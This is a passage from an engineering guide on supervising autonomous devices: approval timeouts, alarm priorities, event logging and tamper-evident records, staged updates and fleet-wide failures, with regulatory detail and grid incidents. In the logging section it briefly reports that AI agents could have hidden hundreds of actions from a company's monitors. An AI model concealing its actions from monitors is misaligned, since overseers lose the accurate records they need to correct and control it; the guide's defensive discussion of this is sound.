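Al-Faruque (2023) reports in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* that the FDA added calibration drift and sensor failure to its list of risks after comments from GE and Medtronic. For some devices, the agency suggests monitoring the sensor and switching to a backup or a fallback mode. A typical insulin system has no second glucose sensor, so the backup is the user, who can compare the sensor's reading with a meter's. The designer should make the system ask for that comparison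 at set times rather than wait for the user to suspect a fault.

Factory checks have to catch a bad batch before it reaches thousands of patients. Fierce Biotech's *FDA demands better response from Abbott over Libre inspection violations* describes a January 2026 FDA warning letter that followed an October 2025 inspection. The FDA said Abbott didn't give outside manufacturers specific accuracy requirements for glucose sensors, and called its proposed remedies inadequate. The letter concerns Abbott's manufacturing of glucose monitors more broadly and doesn't establish what caused the false low readings. Abbott said it was working to address the agency's observations.

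### Waymo's backlog of requests

A patient with a pump supervises one device, but a remote supervisor usually oversees many, on the assumption that few will need help at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote employee to confirm that it has understood the situation. In a blog post a few days later, Waymo wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

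A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a backlog grows. If 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, with 10 requests a minute, every car gets an answer almost at once. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 requests each minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front.

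Each request was cautious and sensible. The trouble arose because a shared cause led many cars to send the same request. A thousand grid batteries would do the same after a disturbance on their network. A supervisor could answer once for the whole group, for instance by confirming that the lights are out in a district. That saves time, but a single wrong answer then affects every car. The group answer should therefore apply only to a defined area, expire after a set time and leave each car's collision protection active.

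Removing the confirmation altogether also has a drawback, because some of the requests may concern a junction where a police officer is directing traffic, which the rules for an ordinary four-way stop don't cover. Waymo's records of how often employees changed the car's decision would show how much safety the confirmations add, but the company hasn't published them.

### When silence counts as approval

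Software that asks a supervisor for approval needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. HiveMQ sells a platform that connects industrial equipment and lets customers build AI agents to act on the equipment's data. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes three levels of supervision for these agents. At the autonomous level, the agent acts without approval. At the supervised level, it asks for approval and applies a timeout rule if nobody replies. At the controlled level, it should act only after a person explicitly approves.

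By default, a new agent carries out every action immediately, without asking for approval. If the owner turns on approval requests but sets no timeout rule, the built-in rule, "Continue", lets the agent proceed after five minutes as if a person had approved. The owner may therefore believe that a person is checking the agent's actions when the agent is only waiting five minutes before taking them.

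Even the controlled level needs checking. HiveMQ says the agent won't act if the time runs out, but the timeout action is listed as an optional setting, and the built-in default, "Continue", applies when no other setting exists. HiveMQ recommends explicitly setting "Reject" for controlled actions. An owner should do that, then test it by leaving a request unanswered.

"Continue" is reasonable when going ahead without an answer would do little harm, for example when an agent changes how often it records a temperature. HiveMQ advises customers to choose it only for actions that are acceptable to run without approval. It also warns that people pay less attention to each request when requests are constant, and that requests pile up if the timeout is longer than the interval between the agent's cycles.

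Rejecting an action can be riskier than approving it. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent asks to stop a production line because a measurement has failed quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the agent cancels the stop and the line keeps running. That may be acceptable for a cosmetic defect, but if a fault could injure someone, a local safety function should stop the line without needing approval.

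The wording of a request can also mislead people. In HiveMQ's example of a supervised change to an alarm limit, the agent writes "I adjusted the threshold" and asks whether this was appropriate, although at this level it is supposed to wait for an answer before making the change. An operator who thinks the change has already happened may treat the request as less urgent than it is. A clearer message would be "The limit will change from 70 to 80 °C at 14:05 unless you reject this."

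### Choices for the designer

An alarm should tell somebody to do something, and its priority should depend on how soon they need to do it. IEC 60601-1-8, the medical alarm standard that the FDA recommends, distinguishes high, medium and low priority on this basis. The same idea works for other equipment:

| Priority | Insulin pump | Robot arm | Grid battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: act now | Insulin has stopped, or glucose is dangerously low | A person is trapped | Smoke in the battery container |
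| Medium: act soon | No sensor readings for 20 minutes | The arm is holding a crate and can't set it down | Cooling has failed, and the battery has cut its power |
| Low: act today | The insulin reservoir will run out tomorrow | The gripper needs more force than usual | One cell is ageing faster than the others |
| Record only | A routine change of dose | A retried grip | A normal response to frequency |

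The designer should estimate how often each alarm will occur before choosing its priority. If a high-priority alarm sounds five times a night and is nearly always false, the designer should improve the detector, because making the alarm louder won't restore trust in it.

Each message should then give the supervisor enough context to decide: what the device has done, what it will do next and by when, why it is asking, and how old its data is. Where possible, the message should include one piece of evidence from outside the agent. For example, when the van depot's agent asks for a higher ceiling, the screen should show the cable's rating from the site's own engineering records.

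The number of devices per supervisor depends on how often they need help and how long each case takes. If requests arrive at random and take two minutes on average, with a typical spread around that average, a standard queueing formula gives these waiting times for one supervisor:

| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait before the supervisor starts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
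| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |

Cutting a supervisor's idle time from 50% to 10% may save money, but it makes the wait nine times as long. The formula also assumes that requests are independent. For events that could affect all the devices, the owner should calculate how long the last device would wait if they all asked at once. With 20 devices and two minutes per request, it would wait 38 minutes, and its fallback has to remain safe for at least that long.

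For each timeout, the designer should choose the less harmful default, either acting without approval or not acting. If nobody answers when the depot's agent asks for more power, the agent should treat the request as refused, because the vans can continue under the old limit. If nobody responds when a pump loses its sensor, the pump should continue a basic dose. If both outcomes are serious, the request should go to a second person well before the time runs out. If nobody is on duty at night, the agent shouldn't start tasks that could lead to such a request.

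Manual practice should cover the task that the fallback will leave to people. A pump user might work out a day's injections with a nurse once a year, using current doses, and check that the backup insulin hasn't expired. Depot staff can run the 27-van program for an evening and set a few chargers by hand. The owner should time these exercises and note where people needed help. Some exercises should take place at the least convenient hour, because those held only on quiet mornings show little about how a tired night worker would perform.

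Tests with users need the same realism, so the fault should appear only after hours or days of normal operation. In a simulator, a tester could make the glucose readings drift down while the pump keeps the display near its target. The tester could then record how many people notice, how long they take and what made them suspicious. Some participants should receive a wrong recommendation while others make the same decision without any recommendation. If the first group makes many more errors, the recommendation is causing automation bias.

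By the same reasoning as in the earlier failure-rate calculations, a test would need about 60 users, all responding correctly, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such users would fail. They should include people who are elderly, hard of hearing or new to the device, if such people will use it. Any alarm meant to wake someone should also be tested on people who are asleep.

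## Keeping records that let a decision be reconstructed

When a safety layer stops a robot arm or a pump suspends insulin, somebody has to find out why. The only evidence may be what the device recorded before anyone knew there was a problem, so its builder has to choose in advance what to keep.

### The minimum record

Suppose the arm that lifts parcels from a conveyor belt closes its gripper on a glove with a worker's hand in it. An investigator needs eight kinds of record:

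| Record | What it contains for the arm |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | The images the model received, the joint positions and the scanner's distances, each with its time of capture |
| The agent's output | The grip it chose and the whole action chunk |
| The command actually executed | What reached the motors, and the movement that followed |
| Safety-layer interventions | Each stop or correction, with the reading and the limit behind it |
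| Software and model versions | The exact files in use, including calibration and settings |
| Operating limits | The speed, force and zone limits at that moment, and who set them |
| Human actions | Button presses, approvals, rejections and requests that nobody answered |
| Synchronized time | One time scale for all of the above, with the known error of each clock |

The arm should record a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. A version name such as "model 4.1" isn't precise enough, because two arms can run the same model in different compiled forms. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, compiling a model sometimes changed when the gripper closed.

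Many devices log only their outputs. For this accident, such a log might contain the line "no person detected, grip from above", which fits two quite different faults. The other records tell them apart, and also reveal faults further along the chain:

| Fault | Saved image | Agent's output | Command at the motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera image had frozen | No hand, and identical to earlier images | Grip | Grip |
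| The model missed the hand | Hand visible | Grip | Grip |
| Other software sent on an old command | Hand visible | Stop | Grip |
| The gripper jammed | Hand visible | Stop | Stop |

The owner needs a new camera or a check for stale data if the image froze, but tighter limits or a different model if the model missed a clearly visible hand. In the Cruise collision, a log of only the car's final command, to pull over, would not have shown the errors Exponent identified as leading to it, such as mistaking a frontal impact for a side impact.

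Saved sensor data can also be plausible but wrong, as with the glucose sensors that read too low. The record should therefore include any available independent measurement, such as a finger-prick test, even if the agent doesn't use it.

### How much storage this takes

Suppose the arm has seven joints and records four values for each, such as position, speed, motor current and commanded position. If each value takes 4 bytes and the arm records them 1,000 times a second, it produces

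7 × 4 × 4 × 1,000 = 112,000 bytes per second

or about 9.7 GB a day. Two cameras at 5 Mbit/s each add about 108 GB. The total is about 118 GB a day, which would fill a 1 TB drive in eight and a half days. Sending everything to a server would take about 11 Mbit/s for one arm and more than 1 Gbit/s for a hundred.

A builder can choose between three ways of recording, or combine them:

- Continuous recording keeps everything until the drive is full and then overwrites the oldest data.
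- A rolling buffer holds only the last minute or so. When a trigger occurs, the device saves the buffer and continues to record for a short time.
- Summaries contain a few facts about each action, which the device sends to a server.

| Method | Data per arm per day | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous recording | 118 GB | Includes problems that nobody noticed at the time | The data is gone after about a week |
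| Rolling buffer, with 20 triggers a day that each save 90 seconds | 2.5 GB | Full detail around each event | Nothing remains if no trigger occurs |
| Summaries of 200 bytes, one every four seconds | 4 MB | Survive the loss of the arm | Can't separate a sensor fault from a model error |

The joint data takes up less space than the video. A 1 TB drive could hold more than three months of joint data, so the arm can record its joints continuously, save video only around triggers, and send summaries to a server.

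Obvious triggers for saving the buffer are a safety-layer intervention, an emergency stop, a human override, the start of a fallback, a sudden jump in motor current, and a disagreement between two sensors. All of them require a person or a device to detect a problem, so a camera that fails to detect a worker produces no trigger. Workers should have a button that saves the buffer after a near miss, and the arm should also save clips at random times. One 90-second clip an hour adds about 3 GB a day, and these clips give investigators examples of normal operation to compare with the accident.

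The buffer has to go back as far as the decision, which may come long before the trigger. For the robot models timed earlier, a minute is plenty. At the van depot, the agent may stop charging a van at 01:00 and the dispatcher may not discover the mistake until 05:00, so the depot needs at least four hours of records. Insulin acts for several hours, so a pump should keep days or weeks of records. A pump can store these easily, because 288 entries a day of 100 bytes each add up to about 10 MB a year.

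### Crashes, power cuts and clocks

An accident may destroy the records needed to investigate it. A rolling buffer usually sits in working memory, which loses its contents when the power fails or when an emergency stop cuts power to the computer as well as the motors. Even data that a program has saved may wait in memory for several seconds before the operating system writes it to the drive.

A small battery or capacitor can keep the recorder running long enough to save its data after the power fails. One minute of the arm's data is about 82 MB, which a drive that writes 100 MB per second can save in less than a second. A builder should test this by cutting the power during a recording, not just by shutting the computer down normally. For a grid battery that may catch fire, the most important entries also need to go to a second device some distance away.

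Staff can also destroy evidence by restarting the arm after an accident. If it runs for another nine days, continuous recording will overwrite the data from the accident. The site's accident procedure should include locking or copying that data before anyone restarts the machine.

The builder also has to decide what the device does when it can't record, for example because the drive has failed. A robot arm can finish its movement and then not start the next task. An insulin pump should keep delivering insulin and warn the user, because interrupting treatment would do more harm than losing part of the log.

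Clock errors can also make a record misleading, and they are harder to notice. If the scanner and the arm keep separate time, an investigator may wrongly conclude that the arm stopped before the person arrived. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 20 parts per million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. After a week without a network connection, it could be off by 12 seconds. To keep it within a millisecond, the device would have to correct it every 50 seconds.

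Correcting a device's clock can make its records appear out of order, because setting the clock back two seconds can give later events earlier timestamps. Each device should number its entries, record the time since it started, and log every clock correction instead of changing old entries.

### Protecting the log and the people in it

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone changed the log. A common method links each entry to the one before it:

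hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Each log entry has a hash calculated from that entry and the previous hash, so if somebody alters entry 500, the hashes from there onwards no longer match. Someone who controls the whole device can still recalculate those hashes, so the device should regularly send its latest hash to a computer that somebody else controls. Sending a 32-byte hash every minute takes about 46 kB a day, and an intruder could then rewrite only the last minute of entries without leaving a trace. This unprotected period grows while the link is down.

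The chain shows that nobody changed an entry after the device recorded it, but not that the entry was true when recorded. The agent shouldn't write the only log of its own actions, especially since METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. In a Simplex design, the trusted side is a good place for the recorder because it receives the agent's command, the monitor's choice and the command to the motors. The agent shouldn't have permission to change or delete the records.

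Detailed records also intrude on people's privacy. Two cameras beside a conveyor film the same workers all day, and a pump's log shows when its user eats and sleeps. Saving video only around triggers is much less intrusive. The owner can also encrypt the clips, require two people to open them, and delete them on a fixed date. Blurring faces works for copies used in training, but the investigator may need the original because blurring can hide the detail that caused the model's error. The owner should promise in writing not to use the recordings to measure workers' performance, because workers who expect that have a reason to cover the cameras.

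The UN rules for event data recorders in cars, published on EUR-Lex, leave out the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. A robot's log usually doesn't need names either, but it does need the date and time, because without them an investigator couldn't match it with the records of the scanner or the control room.

### Why a replay may give a different decision

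With the saved inputs and the exact model files, an investigator can run the model again. The replay may still produce a different movement, for several reasons:

- Randomness. Many robot models start each plan from random numbers. The device has to save those numbers, or the seed that generated them.
- Rounding. A computer that keeps about seven digits calculates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 as 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 as 1. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and a tiny difference can tip a close decision.
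- Different software or hardware. A laboratory computer may run another compiled version of the model.
- Memory. If the model uses earlier images or its own previous plans, the investigator needs those too.
- Timing. The overloaded arm may have skipped an image that the replay includes.
- Compression. A 5 Mbit/s video is only an approximation of what the camera saw.

The last problem can be solved by saving exactly what the model received, which takes less than half the space of the compressed video. Two cameras recording uncompressed video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 images a second would produce about 4.8 TB a day, but a model that makes two calls a second and shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels receives only about 52 GB a day. The video is still useful because it shows people what happened between calls and outside the reduced image.

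If the random numbers are missing, the investigator can replay the decision many times. If 30 of 1,000 replays close the gripper on the hand, the model makes that mistake about 3% of the time in that scene, which is enough to justify a change. The replays don't prove that the same thing happened in the accident, because the real inputs may have differed from the saved ones.

Even a perfect replay shows only that these inputs and this model produce this movement, without explaining why. With a protective relay, the formula shows both what happened and why. But a neural network performs millions of calculations, and nobody could learn the reason for a movement from a printout of them all.

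An investigator can partly work out why a model made a mistake by changing the input. If the model stops making the mistake when the glove is blue instead of brown, the colour probably contributed. The finding is limited to that scene, and another change might have had the same effect. The model's own explanations are weaker evidence. If the model produces them separately from its commands, as LiteVLA-H does, an explanation may describe the scene well but have little to do with the command.

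After an accident, the owner has to decide whether to repair a sensor, lower a limit, correct other software or stop using the model. A good reconstruction is often enough for that, and most such decisions don't depend on a full explanation.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The EU Machinery Regulation, which EUR-Lex publishes, contains two retention periods that are easy to confuse:

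- Five years after an upload. The control system of any machine must be able to log data about an "intervention", and to log which versions of the safety software somebody has installed since the machine was sold or entered service.
- One year after collection. If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and works with varying levels of autonomy, it must also record data on the safety-related decision-making of its software-based safety systems.

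The five-year rule doesn't define "intervention", but the word most naturally means that somebody accessed or changed the software. Another part of the annex requires machines to collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in their software, and the five years run from an upload. The rule therefore may not require machines to keep the five years of emergency-stop records that an owner might want.

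The one-year rule covers the safety system but apparently not the agent's ordinary choices. If a learned model selects the grips and a scanner protects people, the maker has to keep data on the scanner's decisions but could discard the images behind each grip. The maker would then comply with the rule but be unable to explain why the arm reached for the glove. Storage cost is a poor reason to keep so little, since a safety system that records 64 bytes 100 times a second produces about 200 GB in a year.

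Both logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The rules don't give the owner or an injured worker access to them, so a buyer should secure access in the purchase contract. A separate requirement is more useful day to day. The machine must identify the software it needs for safe operation and make that information easily accessible at all times.

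Missing records can also count against a manufacturer in court. Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026) write in *EU Trends and Developments* that breaking the safety requirements for high-risk AI products bears directly on whether a court considers the product defective.

### Record-keeping under the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text reproduced by Better Regulation, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitoring it after sale, and monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

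The Act doesn't list the data that a robot, a grid controller or a medical device has to record. The list in Article 12 applies only to remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a public place. It covers the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A supplier who uses it as a template for a robot arm will have no record of what the motors did.

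The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements. It obliges the Commission to add corresponding requirements, including record-keeping and log retention, to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. A builder should check its current status before citing it in a contract.

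### The logging clause for closed-loop medical devices

IEC 60601-1-10 is the international standard for closed-loop medical devices. The original text, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007), explicitly includes controllers that use neural networks. The logging clause in the current amendment, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), requires a means to log at least four things. For an insulin pump, they would be:

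- the command or reference variable, which is the target glucose level
- the controller output or the manipulated variable, which is the dose the algorithm ordered or the insulin the pump delivered
- the physiologic or feedback variable, which is the patient's glucose level or the sensor's reading of it
- any other measurement from the patient that the controller uses.

The second item lets a manufacturer log the ordered dose without the delivered one. If the tube is blocked, the log shows 2 units of insulin when the patient received none, so a careful manufacturer records both doses.

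The manufacturer has to derive the log's resolution and duration from the device's hazards, as the clause sets no fixed sampling rate or retention period. The log should hold the data for "a reasonable period of time". For a pump, I would take that to mean at least the time between two clinic visits, because the next visit may be the first time anyone looks at the data. The clause doesn't mention software versions or the user's actions, both of which an investigator would need after a recall.

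### Disturbance recorders on the power grid

The most exact rules come from the US grid. The Blue Cut Fire and later disturbances showed that solar and wind plants needed better recorders, according to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024). The resulting standard, NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources*, combines several kinds of recording:

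- Waveforms on a trigger. When voltage, frequency or certain currents leave their normal range, the plant records voltage and current at 64 or more samples per cycle. The recording must last at least two seconds and start at least two cycles, or 33 milliseconds, before the trigger.
- Continuous measurements. At the main transformer, the plant records voltage, current, power and frequency at least 60 times a second.
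- Events in each inverter. Whenever an inverter rides through a disturbance or switches off, it records its fault codes, alarms and ride-through status. Older inverters have to do this only if they can.

Clocks must be within 1 millisecond of universal time, or within 100 milliseconds for individual inverters. The owner must be able to retrieve the data for 20 days and has 15 days to answer a request. If a recorder fails, the owner has 90 days to restore it or submit a plan for doing so.

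These records would have made the Blue Cut investigation easier. A low-frequency fault code next to a waveform close to 60 Hz is direct evidence that the inverter miscalculated the frequency. But the fault lasted about 42 milliseconds, and the clocks of two inverters could differ by 200 milliseconds and still comply with the standard. Investigators therefore couldn't use those clocks to determine which inverter switched off first. The standard also doesn't require an inverter to save the frequency it calculated, the value that was wrong.

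According to Ianni's *PRC-028 & PRC-029 IPs and Data Submittals*, the standard took effect on 1 April 2025 with phased compliance dates. PolicyRisk's *FERC Updates Rules to Keep Solar and Wind from Grid Glitches* gives 2030 as the final deadline for the equipment. The standard covers large plants, so it doesn't apply to a home battery or the van depot. Their owners can still state a sampling rate, a pre-trigger length, a clock error and a repair deadline, as the standard does. They should also add software versions and human actions, which the standard leaves out.

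### An audit exercise

An owner can test the records by trying to reconstruct one past intervention from them, such as a time the safety layer stopped a robot arm when a worker came close. The intervention should be real and at least a month old, and someone outside the team that runs the machine should choose it.

1. Start with only the time and the machine's number. The auditor may use the records but may not ask the people who were there.
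2. Collect the eight kinds of record and note how long each took to find. Data that only one employee or the manufacturer can open counts as missing until the auditor has it.
3. Check the log's hashes against the copies on the other computer.
4. Put all the events on one time scale. Suppose the arm's log shows the stop 0.6 seconds before the scanner's log shows the worker. If the correction record shows that the scanner's clock was 0.7 seconds fast, the worker in fact appeared 0.1 seconds before the stop.
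5. Recalculate the intervention. With the measured distance, the speeds and the limits at the time, the auditor should reach the same result as the safety layer.
6. Replay the agent's decision several times with the saved inputs and model files, and record how often it matches.
7. Decide whether the cause was a sensor, the model, other software, the machinery or a person. If two causes fit equally well, identify the record that would have separated them.
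8. Compare the result with the memories of the people who were there. A disagreement may reveal an action that nobody logged, such as a worker moving a barrier.

The owner should then add whatever was missing and repeat the exercise with harder cases, such as an intervention during a lost connection, one just before a power cut, and one from the oldest date the records should still cover. Ten successful reconstructions of randomly chosen interventions would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of all reconstructions would fail, so the exercise is worth repeating several times a year.

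## Updating, recalling and switching off devices in the field

If an investigator traces an accident to the model in one robot arm, every other arm with that model probably has the same fault. The maker has to find and fix those arms, and stop them from using the model if the fix will take too long. OpenAI could pause its cloud models with one decision, but the maker of an edge device has to reach thousands of machines that belong to other people, some of them offline.

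Suppose a company has sold 100,000 home chargers for electric cars, each of which draws 7 kW. A learned agent in each charger decides when to charge, based on electricity prices, the local voltage and the household's habits. The company has five ways to keep some control over these agents:

| Control | What the maker does | If a charger is offline | If somebody else owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every charger with its location, software and settings | The entry describes the charger at its last contact | The owner may have moved or sold it |
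| Drift detection | Looks for signs that the model has become less accurate | No data arrives | The owner may refuse to share data |
| Staged update | Installs a new version, a few chargers at a time | The old version stays in use | The owner may postpone or block the update |
| Rollback | Returns chargers to an earlier version | Works only if the charger has stored that version | The owner may need a feature that the earlier version lacks |
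| Revoking permission | Ends the agent's authority to act | Nothing changes until the permission expires | The contract may not allow it |

The other four controls depend on the inventory. A week after an urgent update, it might list 91,000 chargers on the new version, 5,000 on the old one and 4,000 that haven't made contact. If a progress report leaves out those 4,000, the updated share comes to 95%, but the maker can confirm the update on only 91% of all chargers. The maker should assume that the 4,000 chargers, which can together draw 28 MW, still run the old version.

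### Detecting drift from little data

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because conditions move away from those in its training data, which engineers call drift. Electric car drivers may switch to a new electricity tariff, a robot's camera lens may cloud over, or a patient may take up running. The operator of a model in the cloud can examine every input for signs of drift, but a car charger may send only a short daily summary, so its maker has to choose which few numbers to collect.

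Some of these numbers can describe the inputs. If each charger counts how often cars leave at different times, the maker can calculate the population stability index, which measures how far a distribution has shifted:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

Here q is the share of cases in each category during testing, and p is the share now. Suppose 20% of cars used to leave before 7:00, 60% between 7:00 and 9:00, and 20% after 9:00, and the shares are now 20%, 40% and 40%. The index is 0.22. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 should be investigated and one above 0.25 is a major shift. But the index only shows that habits have changed, and the agent may still be working well.

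Outcomes are more informative. When a driver unplugs the car, the charger can record whether the battery had reached the requested level. Suppose 2% of sessions fell short in testing, and the maker wants to notice a rise to 3%. Over n sessions, the measured share varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98/n). A rise of one percentage point equals three standard deviations when n is about 1,800. One charger with one session a day would take almost five years to record that many sessions, while a thousand such chargers would take about two days.

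Pooled data therefore quickly reveals a fault that all the chargers share, but it can hide a fault that affects only a few. If 500 of the 100,000 chargers have bad meters and fail in half their sessions, the overall failure rate rises only from 2% to 2.24%, so the maker should also calculate the rate for each region, hardware version and software version. To find a fault in a single device, somebody usually has to compare its readings with an independent measurement, as a pump user does with a finger-prick test. Missing data can also be a sign of a fault, because a charger whose computer keeps crashing will report fewer failed sessions than one that works.

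### A staged update, step by step

1. Sign the software. The maker calculates a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key. Each charger checks the signature before it installs the file and again whenever it starts. A valid signature shows that the file came from someone with the key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the software is any good. The maker should keep the key on a computer without a network connection and require two people to use it.
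2. Repeat the behavioural and timing tests on every hardware version in the inventory.
3. Run the new version without control of the actuator. It receives live inputs on real chargers and records what it would have done, while the old version makes the decisions. If the two disagree in 1% of 20,000 sessions, engineers have 200 cases to review.
4. Let the new version control a small first group, such as 500 chargers. The group should include every hardware version, several regions and some homes with poor connections. The company's own employees are convenient volunteers, but their chargers may be newer than most.
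5. Apply stopping criteria that somebody wrote down beforehand. For example, the rollout might pause automatically if any charger exceeds its power limit, if failed sessions rise above 3%, or if more than 1% of the updated chargers go silent. Silence has to count against the update because a charger that the update has disabled can't report a problem. A person then decides whether to continue.
6. Enlarge the group in stages, for instance to 5,000, then 25,000, then all 100,000.
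7. Keep the earlier version on the device. If the new version crashes or fails a self-check in its first ten minutes, the charger restarts with the old one, without needing a connection.

A device should install an update only when its actuator is idle. A charger can wait until the driver unplugs the car, and a robot arm can wait until it has stopped moving and is holding nothing.

The trial run in step 3 can't show the results of the new version's choices. For example, the new version might choose to start charging the battery at midnight, which could fill it by four, but the inputs would still describe the battery as the old version left it. A trial run also needs enough computing power for two models, which many robots don't have.

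Two weeks without a serious failure in the first group amount to 7,000 charger-nights. Using the same calculation as for the earlier failure rates, the maker can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than about one in 2,300 charger-nights. At that rate, the full fleet could still have 43 serious failures every night, so the maker also needs the larger stages.

Rolling back an update can also cause problems. The new version may have converted the owner's settings into a format that the old one can't read. The old version may also contain a security weakness that the update fixed, so the maker needs a list of the versions to which a charger may return. The maker should update the independent safety layer separately from the agent and at different times, so that one bad release can't damage both.

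### Planned changes to medical devices

A US manufacturer of medical devices may also need the FDA's permission before it releases a significant change. A manufacturer that retrains a model every few months could therefore have to apply repeatedly. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes the changes in advance, so that the FDA can review them together with the device. Ropes & Gray (2024), a law firm, explains that a manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without submitting a new marketing application.

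The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August 2025 after an earlier version in December 2024. A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, listed when the earlier version came out. For an insulin pump, they might contain the following:

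- The planned changes. The manufacturer will retrain the glucose prediction up to four times a year and leave the dose limits alone.
- The method for developing, validating and implementing them. This sets out whose data the manufacturer will use, which tests each new version must pass, and how the update will reach the pumps.
- An assessment of their impact. This covers what each change could do to patients, including in combination with the others.

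The manufacturer chooses the tests before seeing the results, which makes it harder to lower the standard for a disappointing new version. If the retrained model misses more episodes of low glucose than the test allows, the plan doesn't cover its release. Some changes fall outside a plan, and extending an adult pump to small children would probably be one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August version covers when a modification still requires a new submission, along with labelling and quality-system duties. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, points out that the guidance itself creates no legally enforceable duties.

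A plan also doesn't ensure that the update reaches the pump. A patient who never connects the pump to a phone or computer will keep the old model, however quickly the manufacturer releases a new one. A careful manufacturer would therefore include the staged procedure in the second part of the plan, with the size of the first group, the stopping criteria and a way to contact patients whose pumps haven't updated. A plan is also of little use against a fault nobody foresaw, because the repair probably won't be among the changes it lists.

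### When many devices make the same mistake

Suppose all 100,000 chargers are charging, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly switching off in a given minute. About 1,000 will switch off, which cuts demand on the grid by about 7 MW. The cut will rarely differ from that by more than 0.7 MW, and a grid operator would hardly notice it.

If one faulty rule switches them all off together, the result is

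100,000 × 7 kW = 700 MW

This is roughly the output of a large power station. On the 40-gigawatt grid in the earlier example, with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency would rise by about 0.11 Hz per second until generators responded. On a 5-gigawatt island grid with the same constant, it would rise by 1 Hz in just over a second. If the rule switched the chargers on, the frequency would fall just as fast.

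Even a simple rule, such as starting to charge when electricity becomes cheap at 23:00, does harm when 100,000 chargers follow it in the same second, though it is harmless in a single charger. A staged update can fail to reveal this problem because the 500 chargers in the first group can switch only 3.5 MW together. The maker therefore has to calculate or simulate what the whole fleet would do before enlarging the group.

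For routine changes, each charger can wait a random time of up to 30 minutes, so that the load changes by about 23 MW a minute, which generators can follow. The total change is still 700 MW, and a delay is unsuitable for a safety function such as an earth-fault trip. The maker can also keep a third of the fleet on the previous version for a few weeks. A faulty rule in the new version could then change the load by at most 467 MW, but a third of the customers would have to wait for any fixes in the new version.

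### The Virginia disturbance of July 2024

Data centres in Virginia have already demonstrated this kind of failure on a larger scale, with simple rules instead of a learned model. At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230 kV power line and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it several times from each end, because many faults clear by themselves. This one was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit and another dip in the voltage. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* lists six dips:

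| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms |

During the dips, the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Computers can't tolerate that, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, which take over instantly. With the common battery type, the load returns to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. Another type uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to transfer the load back by hand.

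Many of the data centres also had a rule for repeated voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute switched the whole load to backup power until somebody reconnected it manually. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW left the grid and didn't return for hours, although the voltage had been low for a total of only 0.17 seconds. Over the whole disturbance, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, all of it from data centres. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event Recent Large Load Loss Event*, counts about 60 separate points of consumption, which lost between 2 and 85 MW each.

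With less load to supply, the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which support voltage, to bring it down. According to NERC, neither rise was large enough to endanger the grid, but grid operators had not expected to lose so much load at once.

The line's protection and the data centres' rules each worked as designed, but together they caused trouble because the line's protection produced dips at a rate that the data centres' rules treated as a sign of a serious problem. Judging by the times in the table, a threshold of four dips would have delayed the main loss by only about five seconds. No one-minute period contained more than four dips, so with a threshold of five the counting rule would not have disconnected any data centre. A higher threshold would, however, make the data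 centres rely more on their batteries during each disturbance. If they had used a mix of thresholds, they would at least not all have disconnected at the third dip.

### A larger disturbance and new rules

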